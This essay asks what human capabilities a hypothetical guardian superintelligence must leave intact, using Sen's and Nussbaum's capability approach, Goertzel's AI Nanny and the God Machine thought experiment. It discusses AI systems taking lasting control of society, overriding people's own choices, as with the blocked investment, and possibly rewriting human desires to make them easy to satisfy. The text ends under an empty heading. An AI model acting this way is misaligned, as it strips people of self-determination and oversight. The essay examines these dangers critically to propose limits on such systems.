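# Which Human Capabilities a Protective Superintelligence Must Preserve

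## What a guardian AI is and what a capability is

A protective superintelligence, or guardian, is a hypothetical AI system with the power and the task to protect people from violence and from their own serious errors. What a guardian would have to leave people able to do is a question for both the researchers who propose such systems and political philosophers. In political philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which holds that how well people live depends on what they are actually able to do and be.

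Suppose a guardian AI watches over a city. On Monday night a man pulls a knife on a woman, Ruth, outside her building, and a patrol robot grabs his arm before he can use it. On Thursday Ruth tries to sell her flat and put all the money into a friend's restaurant, but the guardian expects the restaurant to close within a year and stops the transfer. Both interventions leave Ruth better off, physically or financially, than she would have been. Monday's left her able to do everything she could do before, and to walk home at night as well, but Thursday's took away her power to risk her flat on her own judgement. The man with the knife lost a power too, and whether that counts against the guardian is a harder question than it looks. Anyone who drafts limits for such a system needs a standard that counts Ruth's loss on Thursday. Income and satisfaction, the two most familiar measures of how people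 fare, can both miss it.

### Superintelligence and the AI Nanny

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person would. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to make its own plans, which makes it more like an agent than a tool. He thought it might become unstoppable through the technologies it could develop, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. If that is right, nobody could enforce limits on a guardian from outside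 once it was running, so its designers would have to build those limits into its goals. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a system whose highest goal was to serve humanity and which had no desire to revolt, but the designers would have to choose that goal.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel designed a guardian of this kind, which he called the "AI Nanny". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) lists its parts, and *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) makes the case for it in an academic journal. He argued that technological advances let smaller groups with less money and education do more damage, that nobody can realistically halt these advances, and that people are losing the ability to monitor them. He thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably respected human values, but he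 did not want a permanent freeze on new technology. He therefore proposed a temporary guardian to limit the dangers while people worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the runaway growth of machine intelligence that he expected. The 2012 paper also allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

Goertzel described the system as mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. A system with that lead would probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, despite the word "mildly". It would draw on online and physical surveillance systems all over the world. It would also control a very large force of robots, connected to home and building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. It could easily handle both of Ruth's encounters.

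The designers of Goertzel's guardian AI would fix its goals in advance and strongly inhibit it from changing them or rapidly altering its own intelligence. It would have a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water and housing, and to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misreading its instructions. It would also be strongly inhibited from taking actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

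This mandate sets only weak limits on the guardian. The majority clause would restrain it from doing what most people hate, but would not help Ruth if most people were content to see bad investments blocked. No clause names anything that an individual must remain able to do. The ending also fits the nanny metaphor poorly. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves, but the mandate is to cede control to a more intelligent AI, and nothing in it returns control to people.

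He was candid about the scheme's drawbacks. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. He agreed that the scheme is odious, but answered that government is odious too and apparently necessary. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records a more damaging objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI just to make a nanny safe. If they are right, the limited guardian loses its main attraction, that people could build it sooner.

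The wider question of a "handover", a grant to AI of lasting control over the direction of society, became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies attacked a view said to be common inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic replied that its chief executive has advocated human control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objected that after a handover people would live in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

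### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

Sen's vocabulary gives Teslo's complaint a sharper form. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, travelling or voting. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if the person chooses to. (AI researchers use "capabilities" for the skills of a system. Capability theorists use it for the opportunities of people, and that is the sense that matters for a guardian's limits.)

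The usual example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. Both may be in exactly the same nutritional state, so an observer who recorded only functionings would record the same thing for each. They differ only in what they could do instead, since the person who is fasting could eat.

Owning a thing is also different from being able to do something with it. A wheelchair can take its owner to work, to the cinema and to the polling station in a city with ramps and lifts, but only as far as the first kerb in a city without them. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factors" for the conditions that determine what a person can get out of a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental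 factors. Illness is a personal factor, a custom that keeps women at home is a sociopolitical one, and a missing ramp is an environmental one. A guardian would also be a conversion factor, possibly the largest. Ruth, for example, can do less with her money on Friday than she could with the same amount on Wednesday.

Permission alone does not make a capability either. The Stanford entry describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and cannot get there. Another woman lives close by but risks bodily harm if she goes. Neither has the capability to vote. The second case shows that violence takes away far more than health, because the threat alone removes the capability to do anything that would mean risking harm. A guardian that removes the threat restores those capabilities, which is the best reason, in capability terms, for wanting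 one.

Capability depends on how valuable a person's options are, so it can't be measured by counting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting in a democratic election. Sen gives the example of people in a region that has got rid of malaria. They no longer have the "option" of living among malarial mosquitoes, but their capability has grown because they can live better lives. A guardian can therefore remove an option without making anyone less free in the sense that matters. It can also leave people thousands of trivial choices while taking away the few they had most reason to value.

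### Sen's case against income and satisfaction

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) examined the leading accounts of what an egalitarian should equalise and found each too narrow.

The philosopher John Rawls judged people's advantage by an index of "primary goods": rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Sen objected that people need very different amounts of these goods to live equally well, depending on their health, climate, place of work, temperament and even body size. Under Rawls's rule, a disabled person gets neither more nor less because of the disability. Rawls had defended setting such hard cases aside, arguing that they can distract moral perception. Sen replied that hard cases exist and that ordinary people also differ widely. He called the preoccupation with goods a kind of "fetishism", because advantage is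 a relation between persons and goods and the index records only the goods. An income figure for Ruth would be misleading as well as incomplete, because it would count the blocked investment as pure gain.

Satisfaction seems a better candidate in that it concerns what goods do for people, but a guardian that shared out its help to maximise total satisfaction would favour the people who are easiest to satisfy. Sen first considered the utilitarian rule, under which a society maximises the sum of everyone's satisfaction. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as another person, a "pleasure-wizard". To illustrate with invented numbers, if the two share 100 units of income, the pleasure-wizard's satisfaction equals the square root of his income, and the disabled person's equals half the square root of hers, then the sum is highest when he has 80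 units and she has 20. Her satisfaction is then about 2.2 and his about 8.9, whereas an equal split would give them 3.5 and 7.1. She does worse both because of her disability and because the rule gives her less income.

One could aim for equal satisfaction instead of the largest sum. With the same numbers, she would get 80 units and he would get 20. Sen found this rule too crude when it is extended to whole populations by always putting the worst-off first, because it ignores how many other people lose and how much they lose. The rule also goes wrong if the disabled person is cheerful and her able-bodied neighbour is hard to please, because it then requires giving more to the neighbour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

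A deeper problem in these cases is that people who live with deprivation for a long time often stop wanting what they cannot have. Capability theorists call the result an adaptive preference. Sen's examples include the overworked servant and the subjugated housewife, whose deprivations are "suppressed and muffled in the scale of utilities". Ruth might be angry on Thursday and relieved when the restaurant closes. After ten years of blocked transfers, she might have lost the habit of thinking about what to do with her money, and she would say in a survey that she was content.

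A guardian could make this adjustment quickly and deliberately. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) relays the warning that a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might modify people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy. Bostrom had already listed fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. Satisfaction is an unreliable measure even for an ordinary government, and a system with those powers could change it directly.

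Sen still counts being happy as one valuable functioning among others, but he objects to people who consider nothing else.

### From an approach to a set of limits

The capability approach makes capabilities the thing to assess but does not specify which ones matter, and its two founders, Sen and Nussbaum, disagree about how to choose them. Sen gives no fixed list and leaves the choice to public reasoning and democratic decision by the people concerned, though he thinks agreement should come fairly easily on a few urgent "basic capabilities" such as minimally adequate nutrition, health, shelter and education. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which she derives from the requirements of human dignity. She wants countries to write them into their constitutions and guarantee each one to everybody up to a threshold below which a person is wronged. A drafter can use Nussbaum's list largely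 as it stands, but would also adopt any flaws in it. To use Sen's approach, someone would still have to carry out the public process of choosing capabilities.

Either version is appealing as a standard for a guardian. An AI ordered to keep everyone well nourished would have to get a fasting person to eat, by persuasion or by force, and a superintelligence would be very good at both. If it were ordered to keep everyone able to be well nourished, it would make food available and let the person decide whether to eat. The same applies to health, education, work and worship. A guardian ordered to secure functionings would have a reason to push people into them, but one ordered to secure capabilities could stop once people had a real opportunity. It would also attend to conversion factors, for example by building a ramp for a wheelchair user before trying to manage that person's behavior.

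Sen thinks fairness matters as well as capabilities. Women tend to live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so favoring men in health care could equalize the capability for a long life. Sen rejects that as unfair. A guardian AI could likewise secure every capability on a list by means that nobody should accept.

But "protect options" is not yet a rule, because two readings that both fit the spirit of the approach can require opposite actions. In the example of Ruth's Thursday, she would lose her flat if the restaurant failed, and with it many things she can now do. A guardian told to keep her options as wide as possible over her lifetime might therefore block the sale, but one told to protect her capability to make her own economic choices would have to allow it. The fast raises the same problem, since a long enough one ends in death, which closes every option.

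The drafter must therefore first decide what goes on the list. The power to harm others needs separate treatment, because on the neutral definition that many theorists now favour, the ability to kill is a capability like any other. The drafter must also decide which mistakes people must stay free to make, and who has the last word when Ruth and the guardian disagree about one of them. Somebody must have the authority to write the list and to amend it later. Each item needs a minimum level, and the drafter needs a way to settle conflicts between items. There are also the practical problems of how to measure what people under a guardian can still do, and how engineers could build such limits into an AI's goals and test whether it keeps to them.

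## Choosing what goes on the list

A drafter who wants a ready-made list will probably start with Nussbaum's. It is detailed enough to test on a guardian, and several other theorists built their own lists by extending or criticising it. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, sets out the ten items. In outline, they are the ability to enjoy:

1. **Life:** living to the end of a human life of normal length.
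2. **Bodily health:** good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** free movement, safety from assault, opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and choice about reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** an educated use of the mind, freedom of expression and religion, pleasurable experiences, and the avoidance of pointless pain.
5. **Emotions:** love, grief, longing, gratitude and justified anger, in a life that fear and anxiety do not blight.
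6. **Practical reason:** forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life.
7. **Affiliation:** living with other people and showing concern for them, with the social bases of self-respect and a standing equal to everyone else's.
8. **Other species:** a relationship with animals, plants and the natural world.
9. **Play:** laughter, games and recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, and, on the material side, property, access to work on equal terms, and freedom from unwarranted search and seizure.

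### The argument from dignity

A theorist has to make a value judgement about which abilities belong on the list and cannot simply derive it from human nature, which also makes possible many abilities that don't belong there. Nussbaum's examples are the capacity for cruelty and the ability to whistle *Yankee Doodle Dandy* while standing on one's head. Adam Smith wrote that people deprived of education were "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their nature, but nobody would say that of a child who never developed either of these abilities.

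Nussbaum makes that judgement by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. A freedom is central if its removal would make a life unworthy of that dignity, and she leaves other freedoms to ordinary politics. She admits that dignity is vague and thinks nobody should settle a case by appealing to it alone. Someone who proposes an item has to show how it bears on entitlements people already recognise. For centuries, most societies did not see a wife's right to refuse sex as a crucial part of bodily integrity. The case for it appeals to wives' equality as citizens and workers and to their physical and emotional health. To defend play, Nussbaum points to women who finish a paid job and then come home to all the housework and care. This "double day" leaves them little room for friendship, politics or rest. In her view, what goes on the list depends on the quality of such arguments, not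 on how many people support an item.

In *The Foundations of Capability Theory*, Claassen and Düwell (2013) argue that the idea of a dignified human life cannot determine which capabilities belong on the list. They turn instead to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who derived rights from what anyone needs in order to act at all. Their worry is more pressing when a superintelligence applies the standard. A higher court can correct a judge who stretches "dignity" too far, but a guardian told to secure dignified lives might decide for itself what that means. A drafter would do better to give it a list of capabilities, with the arguments for each, than the word "dignity" alone.

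Aiming for dignity still leads to different policies than aiming for satisfaction. Nussbaum observes that many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be satisfied without any schooling, and that the court cases that opened American public schools to them relied on dignity at crucial points. She expects a focus on dignity to rule out policies that "infantilize people and treat them as passive recipients of benefit", much as a bad guardian would.

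### Testing the ten items on a comfortable guardian

Suppose Ruth's guardian is excellent at keeping people safe, healthy and entertained. It also decides where they live, what work they do and what happens to their savings, always with their welfare in mind.

This guardian can easily protect life, play and relationships with other species. Ruth will live to a great age near a park full of birds and laugh most days, without ever making an important decision.

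A guardian can secure bodily health just as easily, partly because of how Nussbaum defines it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that she defines health by what people achieve and says little about their freedom. They draw on the health scholar Jennifer Prah Ruger, who describes "health agency" as people's ability to achieve the health goals they value. A guardian that planned Ruth's meals and chose her treatments would satisfy Nussbaum's definition but leave Ruth with almost no health agency.

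Bodily integrity is a harder case. The guardian's best achievement is protecting people from assault, as it did when it stopped the man with the knife. But bodily integrity also covers free movement and reproductive choice, and a system whose goal is to prevent all injury always has a reason to keep people off mountains, out of dangerous neighborhoods and away from risky pregnancies.

The guardian could satisfy most of the fourth item by giving Ruth an excellent tutor, good concerts and permission to publish whatever she liked, so long as nothing she published changed what it did. Emotions would be more difficult because Nussbaum includes grief and justified anger, which a guardian devoted to entertainment might treat as discomforts. If the guardian finds a film that stops Ruth being angry about her flat, it has interfered with something on the list.

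Affiliation does not rule out a guardian that treats every human being as a child. Such a guardian can leave Ruth all her friends. Nussbaum also asks for each person to have a worth equal to that of others, but she explains this requirement with grounds of discrimination such as race, sex and caste. A guardian that overrules everyone alike discriminates against nobody and leaves people equal to one another.

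The guardian breaches the political half of the tenth item, since Ruth has no effective say in the choices that govern her life. Its surveillance also seems to conflict with the ban on unwarranted searches, though the guardian could argue that every search was warranted. The property clause protects Ruth less than she needs. On Thursday evening she still holds her flat on the same terms as everyone else, but she cannot sell it for a purpose that the guardian thinks unwise.

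Practical reason should be the item that protects Ruth, but read literally, it does not. She can form any conception of the good and reflect on her plans even if the guardian stops her from carrying them out. Nussbaum clearly means more. She describes planning one's life as a chance "to choose and order the functionings" that the other items make possible. She also gives practical reason and affiliation an "architectonic" role, meaning that they should shape how people enjoy all the other capabilities. People who are well fed but have no say over their own nutrition are, in her words, "taken care of the way we take care of infants". Similarly, health care that ignores people's need for private time with those they are close to falls short on affiliation, as does a job that ignores relationships at work.

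Austin, who also writes on capability theory, calls practical reasoning an "activation factor" between a capability and a functioning. Ruth takes up an opportunity by choice only when her own deliberation leads her to it. On that view, the comfortable guardian fails on health, housing and work as well as on the sixth item, because it supplies all three without Ruth deliberating about them.

It is therefore unsafe to make practical reason a separate item in a list of ten, because a system that reads the list literally could mark it as done. A careful drafter would write it into the other items, so that Ruth directs her health care, decides on her own movements, and can sell or give away her property. The guardian would then have to count every intervention as a loss to her, even one that left her healthier or richer, though this would not settle which of her mistakes it may prevent.

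### Rival lists and their principles

Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* raises the problem that once theorists start naming capabilities, they have no obvious place to stop. For example, someone's idea of a good life may require skis and lift passes. Nussbaum's main rivals differ from her less in the items they choose than in the principle they use to choose them.

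In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from relations between people. She argues that egalitarian movements have historically fought against hierarchies in which some people could command, exclude or demean others. She concludes that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy. She includes both because egalitarians could not object to forced clitoridectomy, which men use to control women in private life, if only equal citizenship mattered. Nor could they object to the glass ceiling that holds back female executives if only escaping oppression mattered.

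Anderson groups the resulting capabilities by three roles. As a human being, a person needs food, shelter, medical care, knowledge of her options and the self-confidence to judge for herself. As a participant in the economy, she needs education, a free choice of occupation, fair value for her work and recognition of what she contributes. As a citizen, she needs political rights, public spaces she can enter without shame, and private spaces free from others' scrutiny. Anderson leaves out skill at cards because being bad at cards does not make someone oppressed.

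Anderson's list also includes the right to make contracts and cooperative agreements, which Ruth lost on Thursday and Nussbaum does not mention. The list suits a guardian less well on work, because she makes most able-bodied people's access to an income depend on their taking part in production, which assumes an economy that has a use for them.

Rutger Claassen, a philosopher at Utrecht, uses a narrower principle in his book *Capabilities in a Just Society*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his idea of "navigational agency", the freedom to move between social practices, leave one altogether, or have a fair chance of reforming it. This requires three sets of capabilities: "empowerment" (education and civil liberties), subsistence (basic health, housing and food) and political participation. Claassen tries to prove that anyone who takes part in social practices must, on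 reflection, see herself as able to move between them, and must therefore claim the rights this requires. The reviewer expects readers to doubt the "must" but finds the ideal attractive even without the proof. The reviewer also objects that people sometimes care about suffering whether or not it damages anyone's agency.

Claassen's principle applies to guardians because living under one is itself a social practice. Ruth would have to be able to leave the guardian's care or have a fair chance of changing how it works. If a single guardian covers the world, she has nowhere else to go, so the principle requires that she have a fair chance of changing it.

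Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in *Disadvantage*, used interviews to check Nussbaum's list. They thought it portrayed people too much as receivers of goods, and added three categories: doing good to others, being able to live within the law, and understanding the law. They then conducted 38 in-depth interviews in Israel and England, and later another 60, with people who provided or used welfare services. The interviewees first named the most important functionings unprompted, then commented on a card listing fourteen categories. One was a dummy, "complete independence", meaning the ability to do exactly as you wish without anyone's help. They included it partly to expose people who would agree to anything, but nobody endorsed the whole card. They also added a category from the interviews, being able to communicate, which includes speaking the local language.

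Only a few interviewees embraced complete independence. Others pointed out that everyone depends on other people to some extent. But many, especially the poor, called complete dependence a great disadvantage. One man who had been homeless said that food, shelter and health were worthless without a sense of belonging, which also makes a person useful. He opposed ordinary welfare policies because he thought they kept people feeling like victims. A guardian that provided everything could leave a whole population feeling the same way.

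The interviews also suggest a better wording for practical reason. Some interviewees could not see how it could be so important when so few people seemed to achieve it. One thought the real issue was self-determination, which does not require much critical reflection. That seems right for Ruth, who should have a say over her flat even if she has never thought about her conception of the good. Most interviewees also thought "other species" was unimportant, but Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance for such a small and selected group. Their interviews are therefore better evidence that an item is missing from the list than that an existing one is unimportant.

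The legal philosopher John Finnis begins with reasons for action. In *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, Finnis (1985) says that an objective is good if it is desirable in itself or a step towards something that is. He thinks it much more plausible that several objectives are desirable in themselves than that only one is. He had earlier named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. The development scholar Sabina Alkire surveyed 39 lists of basic needs and functionings and, as Wolff and de-Shalit report, found Nussbaum's unsuitable in some respects for her purposes. She instead used Finnis's goods as prompts when asking people in small development projects in Pakistan which changes in their lives they valued.

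Finnis's goods are functionings, so a guardian told to promote them might push people into friendship or prayer. His list also omits property and politics, which he treats as means to other ends. Practical reasonableness is the only good on the list that is an obstacle to a guardian that just keeps Ruth comfortable, because nobody else can exercise it for her. Alkire's method is more promising than the list alone because it uses the goods as questions and lets people answer them.

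| List | Principle of selection | What it adds to Nussbaum's ten | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | What people need to escape oppression and stand as equal citizens | The right to make contracts; recognition of one's contribution; private spaces | Play, other species, and anything else with no bearing on equal standing |
| Claassen | What people need to move between social practices, leave them or reform them | Leaving or reforming a way of life | Separate categories for play, emotions and other species |
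| Wolff and de-Shalit | Nussbaum's list, extended through reflection and interviews | Doing good to others; living within the law; understanding the law; communicating | Nothing |
| Finnis, as used by Alkire | What people ultimately have reason to act for | Knowledge, aesthetic experience and religion as goods in their own right | Political and material control |

Understanding the law may change more under a guardian than any of the other additions. Wolff and de-Shalit were thinking of immigrants and poor families who are confused by a legal system. Ruth would be in the same position if she could not find out, before making a plan, what the guardian will stop and why.

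### Objections to the content

Critics of Nussbaum often call her list perfectionist, meaning it commits the state to one ideal of how people should live. Claassen makes this charge even against her later work, in which she tries to rely only on values that people with different religions and philosophies could share. His paper *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* offers a middle way between her list and Sen's reliance on public reasoning, which critics think leaves too much to procedure.

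Nussbaum mainly replies that the list consists of opportunities, which people may decline. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that she calls the list "thick" but "vague", meaning that it is definite enough to show when a society has failed someone but lets individuals decide how to use each capability. Anderson likewise says that people may decline what she would guarantee them, as when someone joins a religious group that discourages political participation.

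This reply does not cover everything, because Nussbaum herself says that a government must treat people with respect whether or not they would choose it. She rejects an imagined state that gives every citizen a penny, lets them pay it back in return for respectful treatment, and humiliates those who keep it. The high place she gives practical reason is also an ideal. Someone may let her family or her church plan her life, but on Nussbaum's view she must first have had the chance to plan it herself, and some traditions would deny her that chance. A drafter should probably accept the charge and keep the ideal, because without the assumption that people should run their own lives, the comfortable guardian could provide nearly everything left on the list by itself.

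The objection about disability is more painful. If a life worthy of human dignity requires all ten capabilities, the list seems to imply that a person who will never be able to plan her life does not have such a life. One disabled interviewee told Wolff and de-Shalit that it was ridiculous to claim that people with imperfect bodies cannot achieve a good life. Wolff and de-Shalit answered that good health and bodily integrity do not require a perfect body.

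Nussbaum answers that people keep their full dignity however badly they fare, and that others owe them the capabilities on the list. People who need more help to reach the minimum should get it. She wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, with a surrogate exercising some of them if necessary, for example by voting on the person's behalf. But she excludes people in a permanent vegetative state and those born without most of the brain, because she thinks they have no agency of any kind.

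Begon's *Policy Without Paternalism* suggests a deeper revision, replacing "capabilities to function" with "capabilities to control". People would be entitled to control certain central areas of their lives, even if they used that control to live in ways most others think bad. A deaf woman who does not want to hear would then lack nothing that justice requires, if she controls how she communicates and has the means to do so. The change also suits a guardian, because Ruth's complaint about Thursday is about control.

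Nussbaum's use of surrogates creates a danger that did not exist when she wrote. Every human reasons badly compared with a superintelligence, so the guardian would be the most competent surrogate for everyone. A clause that lets a surrogate step in when someone cannot reason well enough could therefore cover the whole population. The clause must apply only when a person cannot make a choice at all, even with support, regardless of how well the guardian would choose.

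The remaining complaint is that the list is too vague to bind anyone. Ratti and Graves say that a company and its auditors may interpret a general ethical principle such as "respect for autonomy" differently, and the same could happen with "practical reason". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned what counts as a capability. His question matters in Ruth's case because if holding property and selling it are two capabilities, the guardian left her with one of them, but if they are a single capability, it took away an essential part of it.

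Nussbaum deliberately keeps the items abstract so that each nation can specify them through its constitution, courts and politics. Constitutions are also vague, yet they restrain governments. But she adds that they give people security only where people can reach a court and have good reason to trust its judges. The comparison therefore holds for a guardian only if someone else interprets the list. The drafter can leave less room for dispute by attaching decided cases to each item, as courts do over time. For example, a note under "being able to hold property" could record that the guardian wronged Ruth by blocking her sale, which the item's wording alone does not settle.

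### How writers on AI have used the lists

Most writers who have applied capability lists to AI had much smaller systems in mind than a protective superintelligence. Ratti and Graves propose that AI ethicists should study how AI tools affect Nussbaum's ten capabilities. They ask which conversion factors, such as ramps for a wheelchair user, a tool's designers have taken for granted.

The main example is an algorithm that predicted patients' health risks and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. It used past spending on health care as a stand-in for medical need. Spending reflects need only for people who have access to care, because someone who cannot get to a doctor spends little however ill she is. The designers had assumed a conversion factor, access to care, that many patients lacked.

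Ratti and Graves turn this idea into a four-step audit. The developers document how they built the tool. Software then searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists on the company's staff analyse what it finds. Finally, the ethicists or social scientists meet the developers to discuss design changes. Ratti and Graves illustrate the method with an imaginary tool that selects diabetic patients for a meal-delivery programme. Developers who assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave will fail people who are homeless.

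This audit would find some of a guardian's faults, such as a protection that works only for people with a fixed address. But it checks only whether people can benefit from a tool, so it would miss what happened to Ruth, who cannot refuse the benefit. Ratti and Graves do want designers to consider a patient's health agency, partly because adults choose what they eat, so delivering good food achieves little unless they want it. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to make them want it. The drafter would then need a reason to respect Ruth's choices that holds even if overriding them would work.

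A companion piece, *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025), uses the capability approach to separate tasks that people often confuse. One is to judge an AI system's outputs and goals by an outside standard, which requires little technical knowledge. Another is to build the system so that its data, training and trained model reflect that standard. A list of capabilities serves the first task almost as it stands, but engineers would have to translate it into design choices for the second.

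A bolder use of the list is to claim that people are owed access to AI. Buccella (2022), in *"AI for all" is a matter of social justice*, argues that a just society must grant everyone the central capabilities, which means providing whatever people need to have them. Some technologies change society so much that they become one of those needs. If AI is such a technology, justice requires that everyone have access to it, including enough understanding to use it.

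Buccella supports the claim by going through seven of Nussbaum's items. Her examples are that AI protects life by helping to predict natural disasters, assists in surgery and diagnosis, and runs alarm systems that lock the doors when someone tries to break in. She concedes that she has no exact criterion for when AI has transformed a capability. Her examples show that AI is useful for each item, but not that a life with dignity requires it. She also leaves out emotions, play and practical reason, and a guardian's record matters most for practical reason.

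A drafter should still keep her condition that a society granting people a capability must also let them opt out of it. Meeting that condition becomes harder as her main claim becomes more true, because if people need AI to see a doctor, find work or keep up with friends, anyone who refuses AI loses those things too. A right to refuse the guardian's help would mean little unless some clinics, employers and schools could still serve people without it.

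### What lists written before AI leave out

An advocate for a new item can use the test Nussbaum applied to play, which is to show how the proposal bears on what people already accept. Two candidates seem strong enough to consider, and the older lists nearly include both.

One candidate for the list is being needed by other people. Anderson includes recognition for one's contribution to the economy, and Wolff and de-Shalit include doing good to others. An anti-poverty officer they interviewed counted "being valued" among the most important functionings. They also report that some severely disabled people are upset that they can't make a visitor a cup of tea, and they quote a poor person from Ghana who said that being poor is knowing what is good and being unable to do it. In all these cases, people lack the means to help or the credit for having helped. Under a guardian, people could have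 all the means they wanted and still be unable to do good, because the guardian would already have done it.

This changes how we should judge Ruth's Thursday, because the guardian also prevented her from helping her friend. The link from helping a friend to affiliation and self-respect is as direct as the one Nussbaum drew for play.

Being needed is difficult to guarantee. A guardian should not leave people in trouble so that others can rescue them, and if it invented needs for people to meet, their usefulness would be a pretence. A narrower item avoids both problems. The guardian should stand back when someone is willing to help and the person in need would rather have her help than the guardian's. Her help will often be worse than the guardian's, and in an emergency the difference may be too great to accept.

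The other candidate is being able to understand the world without relying on the guardian. Nussbaum asks for an adequate education, and Anderson for knowledge of one's circumstances and options. A guardian could meet both requirements by teaching Ruth well and answering all her questions. She would know a great deal, but all of it would come from the system whose conduct she might want to challenge. Ratti and Graves note that even present AI tools affect what people think they can achieve, by making some possibilities visible and obscuring others. The new item would also require that Ruth be able to check what the guardian tells her against people, records and instruments that it does not control.

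Access to independent records would not be enough. Nussbaum distinguishes "internal" capabilities, the abilities a person has developed, from "combined" capabilities, which also include the conditions for using them. She observes that people can lose an internal capability if they have no opportunity to use it. If a guardian judged Ruth's investments for her for twenty years and then let her judge them herself, she might no longer know how.

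The item also could not require every person to understand everything. Nobody today has mastered medicine, tax law and the electricity grid, and people get by because they can ask others who know these subjects. Nussbaum assigns capabilities first to individuals and only derivatively to groups, but this capability cannot survive in one person alone. For Ruth to question the guardian's forecast that the restaurant will close within a year, somebody in the city must still know how to judge a restaurant.

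## Deciding whether people must stay able to do violence

None of these lists, from Nussbaum's to Finnis's, includes an ability to stab someone. The man who pulled a knife on Ruth lost that ability when the patrol robot caught his arm. It counts as a capability on the neutral definition, but neither Nussbaum nor any of her rivals would give it back to him. The guardian's choice of method still matters, because some ways of stopping a man with a knife also take away capabilities that are on the lists, from him and from people who would never hurt anyone.

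### The God Machine

The most intrusive way to prevent violence is to change the attacker's mind for him. In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a computer that does this. They had already argued for "moral enhancement", which means strengthening people's altruism, sense of justice and self-control, with drugs if necessary. They think human moral psychology evolved in small groups and is too short-sighted for a world with nuclear weapons and a changing climate. The computer, which they call the God Machine, is a backstop for people on whom enhancement fails.

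In the story, set in 2050, scientists have altered the genes of human embryos so that each neuron gives off a signal when it fires and responds to light from outside. A worldwide network carries the signals to a computer that teaches and improves itself. The computer monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

The machine rarely intervenes, and it ignores small lies and infidelities. But when someone has formed the intention to murder and will inevitably act on it, the machine makes him "change his mind". He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person and credits his moral education. People know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. Some love freedom so much that they take extra classes and therapy to get rid of their wicked desires, so that the machine will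 never have a reason to intervene.

The people in the story disagree about which acts the machine should prevent, including whether it should stop adultery or cheating in exams. The machine itself decides to prevent only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons then close.

Savulescu and Persson argue that people lose little by this. Those who choose to act decently choose as freely as before, because the machine does not intervene in their choice. The law already forbids and punishes murder, so the machine only makes impossible what nobody was free to do anyway. A would-be murderer is also better off changing his mind than serving a life sentence, and his intended victim survives.

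People who volunteer for the machine may even gain autonomy, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. When he begged them to untie him, they followed his considered judgement by pulling the ropes tighter. Criminals would seldom volunteer, so some people would have to live under the machine against their will. Savulescu and Persson accept that this subjects those people to an alien will, but justify it with John Stuart Mill's principle that a society may use power over its members to prevent harm to others.

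Mill's principle gives the guardian a reason to prevent the harm, but a robot that catches an attacker's arm satisfies the principle as well as a computer that rewrites the attacker's decision. The 2012 paper is inconsistent about which kind of intervention it means. One passage describes people under the machine as still able to form immoral intentions but unable to act on them, which fits the robot better.

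### The freedom to fall

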